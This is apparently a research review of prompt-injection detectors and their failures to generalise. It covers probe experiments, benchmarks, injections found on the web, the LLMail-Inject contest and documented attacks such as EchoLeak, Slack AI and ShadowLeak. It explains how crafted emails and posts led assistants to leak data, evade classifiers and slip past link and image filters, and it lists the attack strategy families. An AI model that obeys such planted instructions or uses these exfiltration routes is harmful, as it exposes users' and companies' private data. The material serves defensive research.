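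The overall gap of 8.4 points understates the problem on many of the datasets. Collections of everyday instructions lower the average, because the probe classified them almost perfectly whether or not it had trained on them. On five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average. Those five exclude BIPIA, which is 95 percent malicious in this study and had a much larger gap.

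The type of attack poorly predicted how well the probe performed. The probe caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench but 42.8 percent of HarmBench, although both are lists of harmful requests. Among indirect injections, it caught 98.9 percent of InjecAgent's attacks, but its accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1 percent.

Performance on InjecAgent also depended on the language model that supplied the activations. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of the attacks, although its cross-validation AUROC was slightly higher than the Llama probe's, so cross-validation would not have revealed this failure to a developer. The Llama probe's 98.9 percent recall also needs caution, because none of the study's five all-benign datasets consists of tool outputs. A detector that flagged every tool output would have perfect recall on InjecAgent, and the benign datasets would not reveal its false alarms.

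### Signs that the probes recognise the source

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing. Prompts therefore contain information about their source that a detector could use, though this result alone doesn't show that the detector does use it.

That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play. On the raw activations, the classifier was right 89.1 percent of the time.

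To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weights of probes trained on different combinations. If a feature really indicates an attack, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing. Fomin defines the retention of feature j as

rⱼ = the minimum, over all datasets i, of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

where wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. An invented example with three datasets shows how it works:

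| Feature | Weight, all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands secrecy from the model | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| Contains a numbered list | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |

The numbered-list feature loses 85 percent of its weight when dataset B is left out of training, which suggests that the probe used it mainly to recognise B's attacks. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if it retains less than half of its weight.

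Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28 percent) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44 percent). On Llama, the share rises from 14 to 56 percent as the cut-off for counting a feature as a shortcut rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts would have passed a simpler check because they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones. One of these six kept only 3 percent of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

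A feature with low retention may still be useful. If only one dataset contains password theft, a feature that correctly identifies requests for passwords will lose weight when that dataset is left out. The password game Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts, and some of these may be features that a detector should have.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting all the identified shortcuts from the Llama probe only lowered its mean AUROC on the left-out mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to the probe relying instead on other features that carry much of the same information. But the result could also mean that the shortcuts never mattered much, and this experiment can't show which explanation is right.

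Another experiment gave a clearer result. Before training the probe, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best reveal a prompt's source. The probe's overall result on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, although it should have improved if those directions were only distractions. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Some of the information that reveals the source apparently also helps to identify attacks. Fomin considers the results consistent with this overlap, but not proof of a causal link.

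This was one of seven fixes that Fomin tried, most of them standard methods for making classifiers work in new domains:

| Fix | Change on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that reveal the source | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
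| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the methods Fomin tried comes close to recovering the performance lost on unseen datasets. Training against a second network improved results greatly on some datasets and worsened them greatly on others. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

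### What a probe can learn instead of harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what such probes respond to, using controlled experiments with harmful requests. They concluded that the probes learn trigger words and typical ways of phrasing an instruction, not how to recognise harm. The experiments did not include prompt injections, but the probes work the same way as Fomin's.

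Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was always above 98 percent on new prompts from the same two datasets, but fell sharply on other datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on the harmful prompts of BeaverTailsEval detected 29.0 percent of the prompts in HarmBench and 41.7 percent of those in AdvBench. When ForbiddenQuestions replaced BeaverTailsEval in training, the probe detected only 7.5 and 15.2 percent, respectively.

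They then tried a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, which only counts words and short word sequences and does not use a language model. On prompts from its own training datasets, its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was mostly above 95. A classifier can therefore score high on that test without understanding what a prompt means.

In the next experiment, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that recognised harm would call the new prompts benign. The Llama probe did so for only 20.6 percent of the altered AdvBench prompts. (The paper doesn't define accuracy on these prompts, but its discussion implies that it means the share labelled benign.)

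GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, and the same probe labelled 96.0 percent of them benign. Since the prompts were harmless both times, the difference must come from their wording.

The probes also reacted to single words. They raised false alarms on 40 to 80 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that contain alarming words. Using another layer of the language model or another type of classifier did not solve the problem.

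When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether a prompt was safe, they answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 percent of the prompts in four datasets. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm but that the probes don't use this understanding. But the test used only original prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models would judge the altered ones correctly.

### Released detectors

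A product team is more likely to download a ready-made detector than to train a probe. Fomin tested several such detectors on the same prompts. The first three columns of figures show percentage recall on harmful requests, jailbreaks and indirect injections outside InjecAgent, and the fourth shows percentage recall on attempts to extract a password.

| Detector | Harmful | Jailbreak | Indirect | Password | False-positive rate |
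|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| deepset v2 | 99.8 | 96.6 | over 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Fomin's probe, dataset left out | 69.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 6.8 |

Each detector failed somewhere. The deepset detector caught nearly all the injections but also flagged more than four in five benign prompts. Llama Guard, trained to recognise harmful requests, missed most of the injections. The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. In a separate test of four versions, recall on indirect injections ranged from 11 to 93 percent, and the version with the highest recall had a false-positive rate of 18.9 percent.

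The perfect scores on password extraction may be due to the system prompt rather than the attacks. Fomin placed the same prompt, which states a password and forbids revealing it, before every attack in that group, so a detector that reacted to this prompt would flag them all.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that could benefit if customers lose trust in existing detectors. However, the main finding is also unfavorable to Fomin's own probes, and the code is public. The comparison with other products warrants more caution. Fomin writes that the probes catch more indirect injections than Prompt Guard 2 at equal false-positive rates, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3 percent in the paper's own results and the probe caught 20.5 percent.

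An independent test in *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found similar weaknesses in ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold using deepset's benign prompts, then applied it to other data. The share of attacks the detectors missed ranged from 1 to 97 percent. They typically gave missed attacks scores very close to 0, so a developer looking at the scores would have had no sign that the detector might be wrong.

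All three detectors missed indirect injections that changed the model's behaviour without asking for anything harmful, such as instructions to answer in another language. Biswas traced this to a bias towards harmful content, similar to the one Wang and colleagues had found in probes. Alarming wording triggered the detectors, while the presence of a planted instruction in a document had little effect. They may therefore miss a planted request for the airline to refund a booking, which contains no alarming words.

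### From a left-out dataset to an application

Testing a detector on a public dataset left out of its training still doesn't test it on a particular application's traffic, such as an airline's. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) came closer to a real deployment by testing fifteen released detectors on the outputs of an agent's tools. These came from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service agents for a shop and an airline.

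Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and without any attack, so every output was benign by construction. Then Liu planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again and labelled every output that had changed as injected. In τ-bench, the attacks were in the shop's product names. The table gives the recall of five of the detectors, in percent, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent on each benchmark:

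| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |

A developer who chose the detector that ranked first on BIPIA would have got one of the worst detectors for AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, a correlation of 0.28 could arise by chance even if the rankings were unrelated.

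False positives were more predictable. Detectors that flagged many benign outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, with a correlation of 0.67. But a low false-positive rate on emails and web pages did not guarantee a low one on tool outputs.

PIGuard succeeds on BIPIA because its published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as emails with and without planted attacks. Liu tested PIGuard only on BIPIA attacks that were not in its training data, but these came from the same collection and appeared in the same kinds of document. The 95.1 percent is therefore much like a result from a random split.

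PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard detected 52.1 percent of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8 percent of those containing a new one. Only nine attacks were new, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no benefit from training on the attack text. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of their attacks in the agent-related part of its training data. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs, and that training on the particular attacks matters less.

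Both benchmarks use simulated tools and data, and real tool outputs are messier. Liu also set each detector's threshold using the same benign outputs that appeared in the test, which a deployed product can't do. The study still gives the airline a practical reason to ask whether a detector's training data contained anything like booking records and receipts.

A detector's performance doesn't always drop on a new dataset. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for injections that wait for a trigger, trained on Enron emails with planted attacks. On other collections, including Wikipedia articles, its AUROC stayed at 0.9996 or higher. But the test used documents cut to 100 words and the same kind of attack throughout, so only the surrounding text was new. In Fomin's test, the attacks, the surrounding text and the labelling rules could all change at once.

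A detector's accuracy could drop more at the airline than it did in Fomin's tests. A left-out dataset may not be entirely new to the detector, since Fomin found that 10.5 percent of the texts, all benign, were exact copies across datasets. When Fomin left out a whole category of attack, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. An attack built around the airline's refund tool might be as unfamiliar as a new category, and the attacker could also revise it after each failure, whereas the attacks in a dataset stay fixed.

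The gap could also overstate the loss, because public datasets use different definitions of an attack. In BIPIA, even a planted request to recommend a book counts as one. Biswas excluded such cases because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. Some of the probe's errors on BIPIA may therefore come from differences in labeling, which the airline could avoid by labeling all its data by the same rule.

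The airline can also train a detector on its own benign traffic, which the leave-one-dataset-out test deliberately rules out. Fomin's probe flagged 17.4 percent of Enron emails when it had seen none from that archive, but only 0.8 percent after training on other Enron emails. Data that only resembles the airline's traffic may be enough. *LLMail-Inject* calibrated its defences partly on synthetic emails, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and the individual defences flagged between 0 and 5.7 percent of 1,000 Enron emails. The resemblance may need to be close, however, since *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that thresholds set on curated benign prompts raised more false alarms on prompts from real users.

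On benign traffic, the airline's detector might therefore do almost as well as it does on a random split. But the airline has no comparable sample of next year's attacks, so the result on a left-out dataset is a better forecast of how well the detector will handle them, and even that may be too optimistic.

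## How attacks on deployed systems differ from those in the datasets

Attacks on deployed systems can be opportunistic or targeted. Opportunistic attackers leave generic text where some model may read it, usually on a web page. Targeted attackers choose one application and study it before attacking. A public dataset could represent opportunistic attacks fairly well but targeted ones poorly.

### Injections on the open web

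The best evidence on opportunistic attackers comes from searches of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. It then reviewed the 27,860 matches in groups and found that 12,075 were injections. The rest were harmless uses of the same phrases, such as those in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

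The injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). In 81 percent of cases, the site's own operator had put the text there. An operator can put the same line on every page of a site, so the figure of 12,000 overstates the number of separate authors. Most of the other injections were in material such as job postings, where one host may carry text from many independent contributors.

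Khodayari and colleagues then added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 injections, which they sorted by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Purpose | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
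| Make an AI system reveal itself | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Disruption mostly means telling the model to return random numbers or endless nonsense. Much of this text seems to come from website owners who object to scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk), and little of it was written to steal from anyone.

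Google reached a similar conclusion from a search of Common Crawl. Its analysts matched known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and instructions meant to improve AI summaries for readers. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these seemed to be experiments or jokes. The analysts saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

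Google also repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 injections to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The growth is a reason to keep measuring, but the airline can't use it to estimate how many injections to expect.

### How closely web injections resemble the datasets

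The web injections and the benchmark templates are worded very similarly. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 percent of the web injections contain an instruction to abandon the model's task, and 99 percent of the benchmark templates in PIAtlas manipulate instructions in much the same way. But the search method guarantees much of this agreement, because they took their search phrases from research papers, benchmarks and published attacks and could only find injections that used similar language. They describe their count as a lower bound and warn that the search may miss obfuscated, implicit and non-English injections. It would not have found an email like the one OpenAI described, which looks like a colleague's follow-up on paperwork.

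The web injections are also very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95 percent of the injections. A detector trained on public data would probably catch most of them, because people who write opportunistic injections use the same few sentences as dataset makers.

The requests and the placement differ more. Injections in agent benchmarks usually request something an attacker would want, such as a payment or a stolen file, but web injections rarely do. About 87 percent of the web injections are also invisible to human readers because they appear in HTML comments, in the HTTP headers sent with a page, or in text the same colour as the background. A dataset that stores only the text of an attack omits its placement, which could help a detector.

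Placement also affects whether an injection works. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. When the models received only the plain text of each page, they followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs, and the smallest models did so in 8 percent. When they received the page's HTML, which shows that a passage is hidden, the rate was 1.1 percent, though some of that drop came from pages too long for the models to process. Even so, two applications that read the same page with the same model may differ in risk because one strips the formatting first.

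Neither search covers the places where an airline's assistant would encounter attacks. Common Crawl contains no inboxes or attachments and little from pages that require a login. Khodayari and colleagues note that customer-support agents often work in such places. They also found that the few data-theft attempts mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems.

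### EchoLeak

The best-documented targeted attack is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security developed against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her emails, files and chats and adds the relevant passages to its context. The researchers showed that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email, which she did not have to open.

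*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of an email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The email presented its instructions as routine steps for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier did not block it. To make Copilot retrieve the email for as many questions as possible, the attackers divided it into sections headed as guides to common staff matters, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. The email also told the recipient not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot then left it out of the sources it cited.

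The researchers also needed a way to get the data out. They had Copilot put it in the address of an image, which the employee's browser would load automatically, sending the data with the request. Microsoft had two safeguards: Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. The researchers got past them with a way of writing links that the filter didn't recognise and an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

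Aim Security reported the attack to Microsoft in early 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May, before anyone published the details, and found no evidence that criminals had used it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

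The attackers had to know which sources Copilot searches, what employees tend to ask, which links its filter missed and which sites the browser trusted. They didn't need access to the victim's Copilot or knowledge of a particular company, and they didn't know how Copilot's search engine worked. The attack targeted a product, so every organisation that used Copilot was vulnerable to the same email.

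A public dataset would probably have stored EchoLeak as one suspicious email. That record would be enough to test an injection classifier, but it would leave out the mailbox search, the confidential files, the link filter and the browser's list of approved sites. Without these, nobody could tell whether the email was dangerous. Microsoft could have stopped this version of the attack by repairing the link filter, without improving the classifier.

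Ravia blames the classifier's failure partly on a shortage of good datasets of real injections, and argues that an email addressed to its human reader is inherently hard to detect. His company sells protection against such attacks. But by his own account, the email told the reader to pick out the most sensitive information from earlier messages and other documents, which is a strange thing to ask of an employee. Ravia calls this the attack's main warning sign, because an outsider's email had no reason to refer to internal data. EchoLeak therefore shows that careful wording fooled one classifier in use at a large company, but a detector that looked for external text requesting internal data might have caught it.

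### Slack AI and ShadowLeak

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. It searches the public and private messages that a user may read, along with uploaded documents (Willison, 2024). PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* describes how an attacker could exploit this by posting instructions in a public channel. In the example, a user has an access key in a private channel that the attacker can't see. When the user asks Slack AI about the key, the planted instructions make it answer with a link that sends the key to the attacker when clicked.

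To exploit the Slack AI flaw that PromptArmor reported, an attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. The attacker also had to know that Slack AI searches public channels the victim has never joined, and had to guess roughly what the victim would ask. Slack announced a fix the day after PromptArmor published its findings.

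The post could harm this victim only because Slack AI searched channels she had not joined. A dataset of attack texts has no place to record who may read what. It also becomes outdated as a product changes. PromptArmor notes that Slack AI read only messages until 14 August 2024, so a test designed that July would have had no reason to include a poisoned document.

ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an email with invisible instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages in the inbox and then visit a web address containing what it had found. The researchers who developed the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

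ShadowLeak resembles EchoLeak until the data leaves. Copilot couldn't contact the attacker directly, so EchoLeak relied on the employee's browser loading an image. Deep Research could visit web pages, so ShadowLeak used that ability to send the data. Because the request came from the agent's servers, a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. An attacker who knew about only one of these products would have written the wrong instructions for the other.

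All three attacks came from researchers who looked for weaknesses and reported them, and two of the accounts come from companies that sell AI security. The attacks show what a knowledgeable attacker can do to a real product, but not how often anyone does it. The web searches count texts by real authors, but those authors mostly had little skill and no particular victim, so the counts reveal little about what a skilled attacker can do. Neither kind of evidence would include a skilled attack on a private system unless the victim noticed and published it.

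### How the application defines the harm

In these three cases, the harm is obvious because secrets leave the company. Other injections are harmful only because of what the application is for. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence asking for approval in a CV. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 real injections that promote a job candidate, on 40 pages, but the number in CVs sent directly to employers is unknown.

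A tool that translates CVs should translate the hidden sentence like any other, but a tool that ranks applicants has to keep it from affecting the ranking. A ranking tool that fails to do this reveals no secret, calls no forbidden tool and writes nothing offensive, so a test for any of these would miss the failure. A weaker candidate gets an interview in place of a better one, and the employer would have to compare the rankings with and without the sentence to notice.

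The employer can't answer this question from the experiment with webpage summaries either. A model that wrote a normal summary counted as having resisted the injection. The same model might still raise the candidate's score slightly, with no visible sign that it had followed the injection.

In recruitment, too, the same text can be an attack or a defence. Khodayari and colleagues report that some application forms contain injected instructions for any AI system filling them in to identify itself. Employers use these to catch applicants who apply by bot. But for the developer of an agent that fills in forms, the employer's text is an indirect injection that overrides the user's instructions. As with the airline's refund request, the right label depends on the application.

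The airline could face a similar problem if it used a model to sort complaints by urgency. A hidden line of text that moved one complaint to the front of the queue would cost the airline no money, and the refund tool's checks would not detect it. The airline would have to decide that queue-jumping is a harm before it could test for such attacks.

### A contest against a defended assistant

*LLMail-Inject* comes closest to a targeted attack among public datasets. The contest's organisers built a simulated email assistant that could search a mailbox and use a tool to send emails. Each contestant submitted an email meant to make the assistant send a specified word to a specified address. An email succeeded only if it reached the model, got past the defences and triggered the sending tool with exactly the right contents.

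The difficulty of an attack depended partly on what the simulated user asked for. She asked either for a summary of her latest two or ten emails, or a question about a project. When she asked about a project, the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. In the hardest scenario, the attacker also had to extract a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

The organisers tested five defences:

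- Spotlighting marks the text of the emails in a distinctive way and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.
- Prompt Shield is Microsoft's commercial text classifier.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has changed.
- An LLM judge is a second language model that decides whether an email contains an injection.
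- The last option combines all of these.

The main phase had 40 separate challenges, one for each combination of four scenarios, five defences and two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini). It ran from December 2024 to February 2025 with 621 participants. After studying the attacks, the organisers strengthened the defences and ran a shorter phase in March and April, which attracted another 218 people. Across both phases, the 839 participants sent 461,640 emails, of which 208,095 were distinct.

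For the later phase, the organisers also barred contestants from rewording earlier attacks. They used software to paraphrase the known attacks, set a similarity limit for each sentence based on the results, and blocked new emails that were too similar.

### What the contest's success rates mean

In the main phase, fewer than 1 percent of submissions succeeded. About 362,000 of the 371,000 emails reached the model, and the defences failed to detect about 180,000 of them. But only 7,200 of the undetected emails made the assistant use its tool, and only 3,000 did so with the right address and contents.

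The organisers also recorded what the model did with the emails that the defences caught, and 19 percent of these triggered the tool, compared with 4 percent of the undetected ones. The wording that controlled the model best was apparently also easier to detect, so attackers had to balance effectiveness against the risk of detection. Many emails got past the defences because they were too weak to do anything.

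The success rate per submission was low, but a third to a half of the teams that tried a challenge often succeeded eventually. The table shows the share of teams that beat each defence in the hardest scenario with GPT-4o-mini. It also shows the average number of failed submissions before a team's first success, across all scenarios and counting only teams that succeeded. The last two columns give each detector's recall when the organisers later replayed all the emails that had triggered the tool, using thresholds that produced no false alarms on a set of synthetic emails. For the text classifier and TaskTracker, recall is for the oldest version the organisers tested.

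| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed tries first | Recall, main phase | Recall, later phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% |
| All combined | 17% | – | – | – |

The LLM judge detected 99.4 percent of the recorded attacks from the main phase, but nearly a third of the teams that attacked it in the hardest scenario got past it. Contestants had written most of the recorded emails against other defences, whereas the teams facing the judge could revise their emails until one worked. The number of tries varied enormously between teams, so 506 is a poor guide to how many any one attacker would need.

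The later phase was harder for everyone, and no submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences active. The organisers had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions and the system prompt, among other things, so they can't tell how much the ban on rewordings contributed. The surviving attacks were harder for the text classifier to detect but easier for TaskTracker, so whether an attack counts as sophisticated depends on the defence it has to get past.

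The success rate also depended on the application's design. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded least often when it had only two emails to summarise, and more often when the organisers put ten in the context. The airline could get a different success rate from the same attacks just by including more of a customer's earlier messages.

After the contest, the organisers tried the attacks on models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, although its attack success rate is below 5 percent on AgentDojo and SEP. They succeeded 23 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 58 percent against GPT-4o. None of these is among today's strongest models, so the rates are out of date. The gap between the benchmarks is more useful, because it shows that a very low success rate for template attacks did not predict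 a low rate for attacks by persistent people. The tasks and tools also differed, so wording alone may not explain the gap.

To see whether the attacks depended on the email assistant, the organisers gave the same texts to GPT-4o acting as a coding agent analysing a data file. The success rate fell from 58 to 37 percent. Contest attacks can therefore work in an application the attackers never saw. But the organisers had given the coding agent the same email-sending tool, so it was still able to do what the attackers requested.

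### Twelve families of strategy

The successful attacks differ in tone and technique. One is written as a chatty note from a colleague who says his boss is shouting at him and offers pizza and beer in return for a quick confirmation email. Others imitate the markers that separate the user's messages from other text, or add an invented conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to help. Phi-3 often followed blunt orders, while GPT-4o-mini usually complied only when the attacker's request seemed to be part of its task.

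The organisers had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks from the later phase into families, ten attacks at a time, revising its list after each batch. It ended with twelve. Judging by their names, they are:

- pretending to have authority
- putting the reader under social pressure
- disguising the wording
- confusing the parser or the boundaries between parts of the input
- copying the format of a tool call
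- making the attacker's task look like a legitimate one
- having the assistant look something up in its context
- inventing a summary
- inventing a policy or a message from the running system
- sending structured content with very little text
- wrapping the attack in a prompt about prompts
- claiming that the situation is a simulation, or hiding the traces of the attack

Several of these would fit attacks on almost any application. PIAtlas also has similarly named classes for false authority, social pressure and disguised wording. Others suggest that the attackers exploited features of this particular assistant. To copy the format of a tool call, an attacker needs some idea of what input the tool accepts, and an invented summary makes sense only when the user has asked for one. The assistant's features also partly explain why contestants used a different mix of constructions from the benchmark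 makers.

A language model produced the list from attacks on one assistant with one main goal, and the organisers don't expect it to be complete. The list is more useful to the airline for suggesting questions than for supplying texts. For example, a tester could ask what a forged booking record or fake output from the refund tool would look like, neither of which appears in the dataset.

### Why it is still a competition

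Contestants had advantages that an attacker of a deployed system would lack. The organisers told them how each defence worked and what the simulated user would ask, reported which stages each submission had passed, and did not penalise failed attempts. Someone attacking the airline would have to work out why an attempt had failed from the assistant's replies, or from the lack of a reply, and the airline might close the account after the first dozen strange messages.

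In other respects the contestants were at a disadvantage, because they couldn't see the assistant's answers or the exact name of its tool. A fraudster who writes to the airline as a customer can read every reply and ask the assistant what it can do. An attacker with a subscription to a product like Copilot could also test attacks privately for as long as necessary.

The ban on rewordings kept the dataset from filling up with copies, but it also made the later attacks more varied than those an application is likely to receive. Real attackers have no reason to invent a new method while an old one works. On the web, 54 templates accounted for nearly all of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found.

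The largest difference is that the contest organisers chose the attackers' goal. Every contestant had to make the assistant send an email, so that the organisers could compare results across challenges. A real attacker first looks for something worth stealing, then for a tool or a gap that will deliver it. Much of the ingenuity in EchoLeak went into that search. Copilot could not send emails on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so even the best contest entry would have failed against it.

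## Telling an attack from ordinary requests in the same domain

Airline customers often write to cancel a booking or to ask the assistant to ignore their last message. Detectors that react to trigger words can block these legitimate requests.

### Over-defence

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call this fault over-defence, a tendency to label a benign sentence malicious because it contains words common in injections. In their example, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI v2 labelled the question an injection, and its attention weights were concentrated on the word "ignore".

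The NotInject dataset measures over-defence. Its creators ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.

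The sentences in NotInject are all benign, but each of the four open detectors tested flagged more than 40 percent of them as attacks. Lakera's commercial detector and Meta's Llama Guard 3 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. To correct these biases, they had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens and retrained the detector with those sentences added. The retrained detector's accuracy averaged more than 83 percent across attacks, ordinary benign prompts and NotInject.

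However, the corrective sentences came from the same model as NotInject and, like NotInject's, contained one, two or three trigger words each. The test therefore couldn't show whether the correction also worked on harmless text from other sources. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later presented the detector under a new name. In Zhuowen Liu's comparison, this detector came first on BIPIA but did badly on AgentDojo.

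### Harmless prompts from public conversations

Shire and Kim tested whether such a correction carries over. Their PIDS-Bench contains 1,472 benign prompts that resemble attacks. They wrote 600 and took the other 872 from three public collections of conversations and instructions, keeping prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Two people independently labelled whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was benign, and they agreed on 199.

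They trained three detectors on attacks and ordinary benign prompts, then retrained two of them with 419 extra harmless prompts that looked suspicious, written in the same way as the 600. The table gives false-positive rates in percent at a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts | Hard prompts from public collections | Hard prompts written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 5.1 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
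| DistilBERT | 2.5 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.2 | 31.4 | 48.1 |
| DistilBERT, extra prompts | – | 39.0 | 1.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3, extra prompts | – | 31.0 | 0.1 |

DeBERTa-v3 had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are attacks), and a perfect score is 1. However, the detector flagged nearly a third of the hard prompts from public collections, which a developer who saw only the F1 score would not expect.

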